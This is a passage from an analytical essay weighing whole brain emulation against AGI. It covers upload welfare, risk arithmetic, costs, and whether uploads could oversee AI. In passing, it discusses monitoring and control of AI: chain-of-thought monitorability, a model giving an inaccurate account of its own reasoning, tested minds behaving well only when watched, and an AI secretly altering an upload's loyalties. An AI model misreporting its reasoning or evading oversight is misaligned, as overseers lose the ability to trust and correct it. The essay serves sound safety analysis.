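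The argument holds even if we are unsure whether an upload can feel anything. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human being's. If each copy has even a 1 per cent chance of being a person, the operators would cause an expected 10,000 deaths by deleting a million copies in testing.

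Emma's makers could reply that her life is good on the whole, and that they can make up for the bad parts with plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad borrow an answer from Schwitzgebel, who says that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once helped her get a pay rise. The makers also can't compensate the early versions of Emma that no longer exist. They could say instead that less scrupulous rivals would treat emulations worse. But if every company reasons like this, together they create the race that each gives as its excuse. The makers could also design Emma to love her work, but her values come from a long process of manipulation, so her enthusiasm can't justify what they did to produce it.

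A faithful copy of the director would avoid some of these problems. It wouldn't need millions of years of adjustment to become coherent, although the engineers would probably have made many damaged copies of other people before learning to make a good one. More importantly, the director could give her consent before the scan, so nobody would have manufactured it. She could agree to monitoring, confinement and a number of staged tests, much as patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without being told.

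A contract signed before the copying would still have limits. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would be bound by a contract it did not sign. The copy would remember signing it, which surely counts for something, and Hanson would see no problem with enforcing terms agreed in advance. But we let volunteers leave an experiment when they want to, whatever they signed. A copy with that right would need somewhere else to live, and a minister who had confined it because it might be dangerous could hardly release it.

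Harsh safeguards might also defeat their own purpose. A decent person who discovers that her friends, her escape and her bereavement were all staged has good reason to stop trusting the people who staged them. If the copy comes to suspect that any situation may be a test, it will behave well partly because someone may be watching, and the tests will no longer show how it would behave unobserved.

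### Ways to reduce the conflict

Bradley and Saad's most sweeping suggestion is a worldwide halt to building emulations and AI systems more advanced than today's, until there is a plan for making them safe and for treating them well. Narrow tools could continue. They admit that this may be unrealistic, and tentatively offer four smaller measures:

- Governments could ban particular designs, such as those that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities.
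- They could pay for research into which systems have interests and which need aligning, since some may turn out to raise only one problem or neither.
- They could tax mistreatment. The tax would depend on how strongly a system shows signs of moral status, multiplied by how badly its owner treats it.
- They could give legal protection to systems that may have moral status, as they have done for some animals.

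Under the tax, a system that scored 0.8 for signs of moral status and 0.5 for bad treatment would owe 0.4 units. Halving either score would halve the bill, so a company could save money by building a less person-like system or by treating it better. The tax would do little to restrain the minister, because her ministry would pay it to its own government. Legal protection would restrain her more, especially if someone outside the ministry had the right to inspect the copy's conditions and speak for it in court. Bradley and Saad doubt that a welfare officer inside the organisation would be enough.

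The minister can also reduce the conflict by giving the copy less to do. An upload that only recommended how to share out the antibiotics, and left the decision to people, would have far fewer opportunities to abuse its position. The operators could then let it keep its memories, tell it when they were testing it, and allow it to retire. But the minister wanted someone who could run the system without asking anyone, and she would have to give that up.

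## Choosing between emulated people and artificial intelligence

An AI system that only gave advice would be less dangerous too, so the minister would still have to decide whose advice to take. Some people who worry about powerful AI think an emulated person would be the better choice, and have argued that researchers should try to emulate people before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).

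### The case for emulating people first

An emulated person would start with human values, whereas an AI system's aims depend on how its makers trained it. People also have much practice judging one another. A minister can recognize ambition and exhaustion in a hospital director, and courts and psychologists have long dealt with people's failings. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of machine. Experience with people doesn't make a person safe with unusual power, but it does make her failings easier to anticipate.

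Uploads might also help to keep AI under control. Someone has to check what AI systems propose, and people are slow and need sleep. An upload could check more proposals if it ran faster than a biological brain, and its operators could start extra copies when the work piled up. If uploads did much of the work that companies want from AI, companies would have less reason to rush AI development. Uploads would fear being stolen and run in secret, so a society that included them would probably police its large computers closely. The same policing might later catch a dangerous AI system.

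A more direct plan is to upload researchers who work on AI alignment and run them faster. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* compares this plan with OpenAI's proposal for an automated alignment scientist and suggests that a human upload might offer a better guarantee of good aims than a language model.

But uploads could work for anyone. Uploaded researchers who work faster could build dangerous AI sooner, and an economy full of uploads would have more money to spend on it. Companies might still want AI for jobs that no upload would accept. Copying would also make a new kind of cruelty possible, since a sadist who stole an upload could torture as many copies of it as his computers could run.

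### One transition or two

In the early 2010s, researchers at two institutes that studied the risks of AI leaned towards wanting emulations to arrive before AI, though they weren't sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of money. Nick Bostrom examined the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he found reasons to doubt each supposed advantage of getting emulations first.

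People might understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI system's, but not after someone had modified the emulation, and engineers can design AI to be easy to understand. Emulations might inherit human values, but people are often not very nice. Preserving someone's values might also require a more accurate copy than producing a useful worker. That is the most troubling point for the minister, because a company could sell a copy that did the director's paperwork long before it could make one that kept her conscience. Emulations might also make the change to machine intelligence slower and easier to control, but Bostrom wasn't sure they would, and a slow change would make several rival powers more likely to emerge.

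Emulations might also only postpone AI, so that humanity had to survive two dangerous changes instead of one. Suppose that building AI without emulations carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. If r is the risk from AI in a world that already has emulations, it is safer to have emulations first only if

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − r) > 1 − 0.20

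which means that r must be below about 15.8 per cent. The uploads would have to reduce the danger from AI by about a fifth just to make up for the danger they brought. If their own arrival carried a 15 per cent risk, r would have to be below 6 per cent.

Bostrom gives reasons why r might be lower. Uploads would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI system would have less of an advantage over its controllers. The group that first developed emulation might also have a long enough lead to build AI without hurrying. He concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first change, but its overall effect is unclear. He thinks promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who is pessimistic about controlling AI, isn't very worried about brain-like AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. If AI were going to arrive decades earlier, extra money for emulation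 would be unlikely to change the order.

### Whether brain research would produce dangerous AI first

The main objection to the plan is that researchers would learn to build brain-like AI before they could copy a person. Bostrom expected this. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that a very accurate emulation could in principle keep someone's beliefs, desires and personality, but that a cruder method would probably come earlier and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". He thought the work would probably lead even sooner to neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's methods without copying anyone.

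Suppose a laboratory discovers the rule by which neurons in the cortex learn. To emulate its director, the laboratory would still need to reproduce her brain's wiring, her hormones and whatever makes other people's distress unpleasant to her. An AI company could immediately put the learning rule into a program and train it on any data. The program might learn as well as a person but have no conscience. Byrnes fears the same outcome if research explains the brain's learning subsystem first.

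The modellers might make this worse when filling gaps in their knowledge. Where they couldn't measure how a circuit worked, they would be tempted to train an artificial one until the whole model performed well, because it is much easier to measure whether a model solves a problem than whether it solves it as the director would. Such a model might resemble her for half a minute and then diverge as learning rules that differ from hers took effect.

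One reply is that copying doesn't require much understanding, just as a clerk can photocopy a letter in a language he can't read. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports a workshop discussion in which Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, concluded that emulation might not help AI research much, because emulation depends more on knowing how single neurons work than on knowing the brain's algorithms. This is reasonable in principle but doesn't fit the field's plan to infer activity in large brains from their structure, which requires knowing how structure produces function. Anyone able to copy a whole cortex could also copy a small piece of it and experiment on it.

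A laboratory could try to keep its discoveries secret until the emulation was finished, but that would be hard for a project that needed thousands of workers. It could also leave out the learning rules and build a frozen copy, which would reveal less to AI companies. But a frozen copy couldn't form new memories, so an emulated director would forget the morning's floods and be little use to the minister.

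Some brain research may be safer than the rest. A commenter who mostly agrees with *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* still thinks that mapping a whole brain's wiring can do more good than harm. A wiring map doesn't by itself contain the learning rules that AI companies would most want.

The history of AI suggests that the danger of emulation research speeding up AI is small so far. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* classifies important ideas in AI by how much they drew on neuroscience. The original idea of a neural network drew on it heavily, but transformers, the design behind today's language models, didn't draw on it at all. The memo estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of annual spending on relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21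 per cent, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI closer by less than a day for each year that remains until it arrives.

This estimate doesn't refute the objection, which concerns a programme big enough to come close to a working human emulation. By then researchers would know far more about the brain than they do now, so the small contribution of past neuroscience to AI is a poor guide to what they could contribute. The objection weakens as AI improves without help from the brain, because AI developers then have less to learn from brain research. But in that case emulations are also less likely to arrive first.

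### How far each can be inspected

The memo's author also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing the model.

This is a good argument against relying on a living person, but an upload would also be software, so its operators could record every variable and rerun the same moment repeatedly.

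| | Living person | Upload | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What examiners can record | Behaviour and coarse brain scans | Every variable | Every variable |
| How well they can interpret it | Poorly | Probably poorly at first | Partly, after years of practice |
| Repeated tests | Few, and she remembers them | Any number, if this is fair to the copy | Any number |
| Past record | A lifetime | The original's, if the copy is faithful | Only its own, which is short |

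The advantage of language models is therefore that researchers have had more practice interpreting them. They are also smaller. Schons puts the largest AI models of late 2025 at around a trillion adjustable numbers, while a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, each of which takes several numbers to describe. Engineers also designed the language model and can retrain it, whereas nobody designed the director.

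Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, so a person or another program can read it. An upload would mostly think in silence, as people do. But written reasoning helps only if it shows what actually led to the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this way of monitoring models is fragile, because developers could lose it as training methods change.

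Researchers can also try to work out what a model's internal activity means, which is called interpretability. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough total along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. They could check this account against the model's workings, and it was wrong. Nobody can yet check a person's account in such detail, but adding two numbers is far simpler than deciding which district gets the antibiotics.

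People also give false accounts of their reasons, but we trust some of them because we have seen what they do. The minister's best evidence about an upload would be the director's record, which is worth little if the copy is inaccurate. Her best evidence about a language model would be tests and a partial view of its workings. At present that view makes the language model easier to inspect than the upload, but not by enough to justify trusting it on its own. Bradley and Saad's objection to total surveillance would also limit how closely the operators could watch an upload with moral status.

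### When emulations could arrive

The choice may never arise in this form, because AI is likely to arrive much earlier. Schons's optimistic estimate in Asimov Press is that if someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. He also extrapolates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars at current equipment and storage prices, so his lower figure seems to assume that those prices will fall. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Sandberg's median estimate for when the technology will be available is 2064.

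Even these dates are only for the first human emulations, which Schons expects to combine data from many brains. They wouldn't have any one person's memories and character, so they would be less useful to the minister than a copy of the director, which would have to come later.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Very capable AI could then speed up emulation by analysing images and planning experiments, but it couldn't make neurons grow or chemicals soak into tissue much faster. The memo divides the remaining work into stages:

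| Stage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning and emulating at least one mouse to check the method | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages mostly have to happen in order, so together they take 7 to 20 months if nothing goes seriously wrong. The memo's summary gives an estimate of several years, which seems more realistic because nobody can confirm within a few months that a copy's character will stay stable for years.

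If an AI system worked out the neurons' rules and assembled the upload, the minister could trust the upload only as far as she trusted that system. The system might have made mistakes that no human could find, or deliberately altered the director's loyalties. The upload therefore couldn't serve as an independent check on the AI unless people could verify the work themselves.

### What an hour of emulated thought would cost

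The memo's estimate of running costs depends mainly on computer memory. The state of 170 trillion synapses, including the variables needed for learning, takes up about 5 petabytes, or 5 million gigabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes, and deleting some weak synapses reduces it to about 2. Nvidia's H100, a powerful AI chip though no longer the newest, holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need roughly 20,000 of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, they would cost $40,000 an hour.

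If the emulation runs s times as fast as a brain, an hour of its thinking costs $40,000 divided by s. The memo's author thinks s could reach about 5. The program has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second the emulation experiences, and all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. At five times normal speed, they have 20 millionths of a second for each update, and the neurons alone take about 11. At ten times normal speed, they would have only 10, which is too few. An hour of thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the $200 assumed in the memo for a senior professional.

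The result depends heavily on how much work the program can skip.

| What the program does | Chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Updates every synapse at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | $800,000–2,000,000 |
| Updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it | about 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Also deletes some weak synapses | about 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Deletes most synapses, starting with the weakest | about 10,000 | $20,000 |

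The usual figure of $40,000 assumes that the modellers can delete about two in five of the director's synapses without changing her. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Deleting all the weakest connections would also introduce a systematic error, which is the kind most likely to alter her character. However, memory capacity determines how many chips the design needs, so tripling the memory per chip would cut that number to a third.

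The memo's calculations and writing rely extensively on Anthropic's Claude, and its appendices are labelled as Claude's work. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and anyone can check the multiplication. But no published test covers spikes travelling between so many chips, so the speed of such a machine is largely a guess.

Schons also arrives at about 20,000 chips for a human brain, but assumes the simplest possible neurons. The memo's neurons are more detailed, and its total is the same only because of the savings in the table. The memo also cites a much lower 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that a computer could match the brain's abilities with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Some 15 H100s could do that for $30 an hour, which is less than many professionals earn. But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to do the brain's work, and nobody knows whether a particular person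 could be emulated with so little computation.

Engineers might try to compress an emulated person by training a smaller network to imitate her. According to the memo, this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but probably wouldn't capture how her beliefs change over months. Compressing her this way would also defeat the purpose of copying her brain, because the smaller network would only simulate her.

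The limit on speed also affects how uploads would live and work. At five times normal speed, a weekend would feel like ten days, so a copy would not spend years alone between conversations. But researchers running at that speed would be much less likely to solve alignment before AI developers overtook them. There would also be few of them, since the memo uses a forecast in which 1 per cent of the world's AI chips could run about 50 uploads at the end of 2027. The chips needed for one upload could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

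Cost matters less for one important job. If the director's copy made 10,000 decisions a year and spent six minutes on each, its thinking would cost between $8 million and $40 million a year. A minister in charge of billions of dollars' worth of medicines could afford that, but a living expert charging $200 an hour would do the same work for $200,000.

### What emulations could still be used for

A year of research made Schons more optimistic about emulation technology, which had seemed absurd to him in 2023, but he also became less sure that it would make AI safer. He now gives more weight to what emulations could do for science and medicine, though he doesn't claim that the safety idea has failed.

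The most popular remaining proposal is to use uploads as trusted overseers of AI. At the workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped set up AI safety organisations, doubted that uploads could keep up. According to Wiley, he said little could have been done to help horses compete with cars. An overseer doesn't have to match the AI at every task, since an auditor can catch fraud without being able to run the company. But a living person with good software could do most of this work for far less money, and without having their brain destroyed for a scan. The memo also warns that the scan might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

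An upload would have an advantage where the same person's judgement was needed in many places at once, or after her death. The public might also more readily accept decisions from someone they had known than from a machine. The memo's author thinks this would add little, because living people can provide legitimacy too. It could even be dangerous, since a familiar face and voice would reassure people whether or not the copy was accurate.

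A more ambitious plan is to make an upload gradually more intelligent, in the hope that it would become as capable as the best AI and keep its human values. Supporters think the brain's tangled design would slow this down and give people time to notice problems. But that design would also make it hard to predict how each change would affect the upload's motives. If a single dose of an antidepressant can shift someone's moral judgements, a large increase in intelligence could shift them much further. After enough changes, the director's record would no longer help predict the upload's behaviour. Tallinn worries that an upload might gain an advantage by giving up some of its humanity, and if so, competition would favour the least human uploads. The plan would also work only if nobody else built AI that was cheaper and easier to improve.

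The most modest proposal is to study human values in an upload. Researchers could restore it to the same state between questions and change one fact of a dilemma at a time. They could also watch what happened in its circuits as it came to care about a stranger. This would need only a few emulations, and they wouldn't have to run fast, so the costs would matter less.

Researchers can already learn much of this by interviewing and experimenting on living people, and from language models, which contain a detailed picture of what people approve of. Studying an upload might also explain how approval turns into concern, which surveys and language models do not. But neuroscience may explain much of that before anyone finishes an emulation. A single upload could also be unrepresentative, and if it could suffer, repeatedly running it through painful dilemmas would wrong it. I expect this proposal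 to be useful eventually, but too late to guide the design of the first very powerful AI systems.

### Whether to pay for emulation research now

The memo's author thinks emulations could matter most if governments agreed to halt AI development and kept to the agreement long enough for someone to finish an emulation. Suppose the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months to complete. Extra funding that brings it forward by Δ months makes a difference only if the agreement would have collapsed during those months. The chance of that is about

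h × Δ × e^(−hT)

It is highest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, the author's estimate for $100 million spent before AGI, the maximum is about 0.9 per cent. The author uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be that favourable.

The author then guesses that there is a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful for safety at all, and a 10 per cent chance of a halt if they are. The author also assumes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these estimates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1, or three in a million.

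If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, even this small figure amounts to about 24,000 expected lives saved for $100 million. The author's advice against the investment therefore depends on there being better ways to spend the money on the same danger. The result also rests on guesses that nobody can check. If emulations had a 50 per cent chance of being useful and governments had a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt, the benefit would be 25 times as large. The calculation leaves out the chance that emulation research makes AI more dangerous, as well as the scientific and medical benefits that Schons now puts first.
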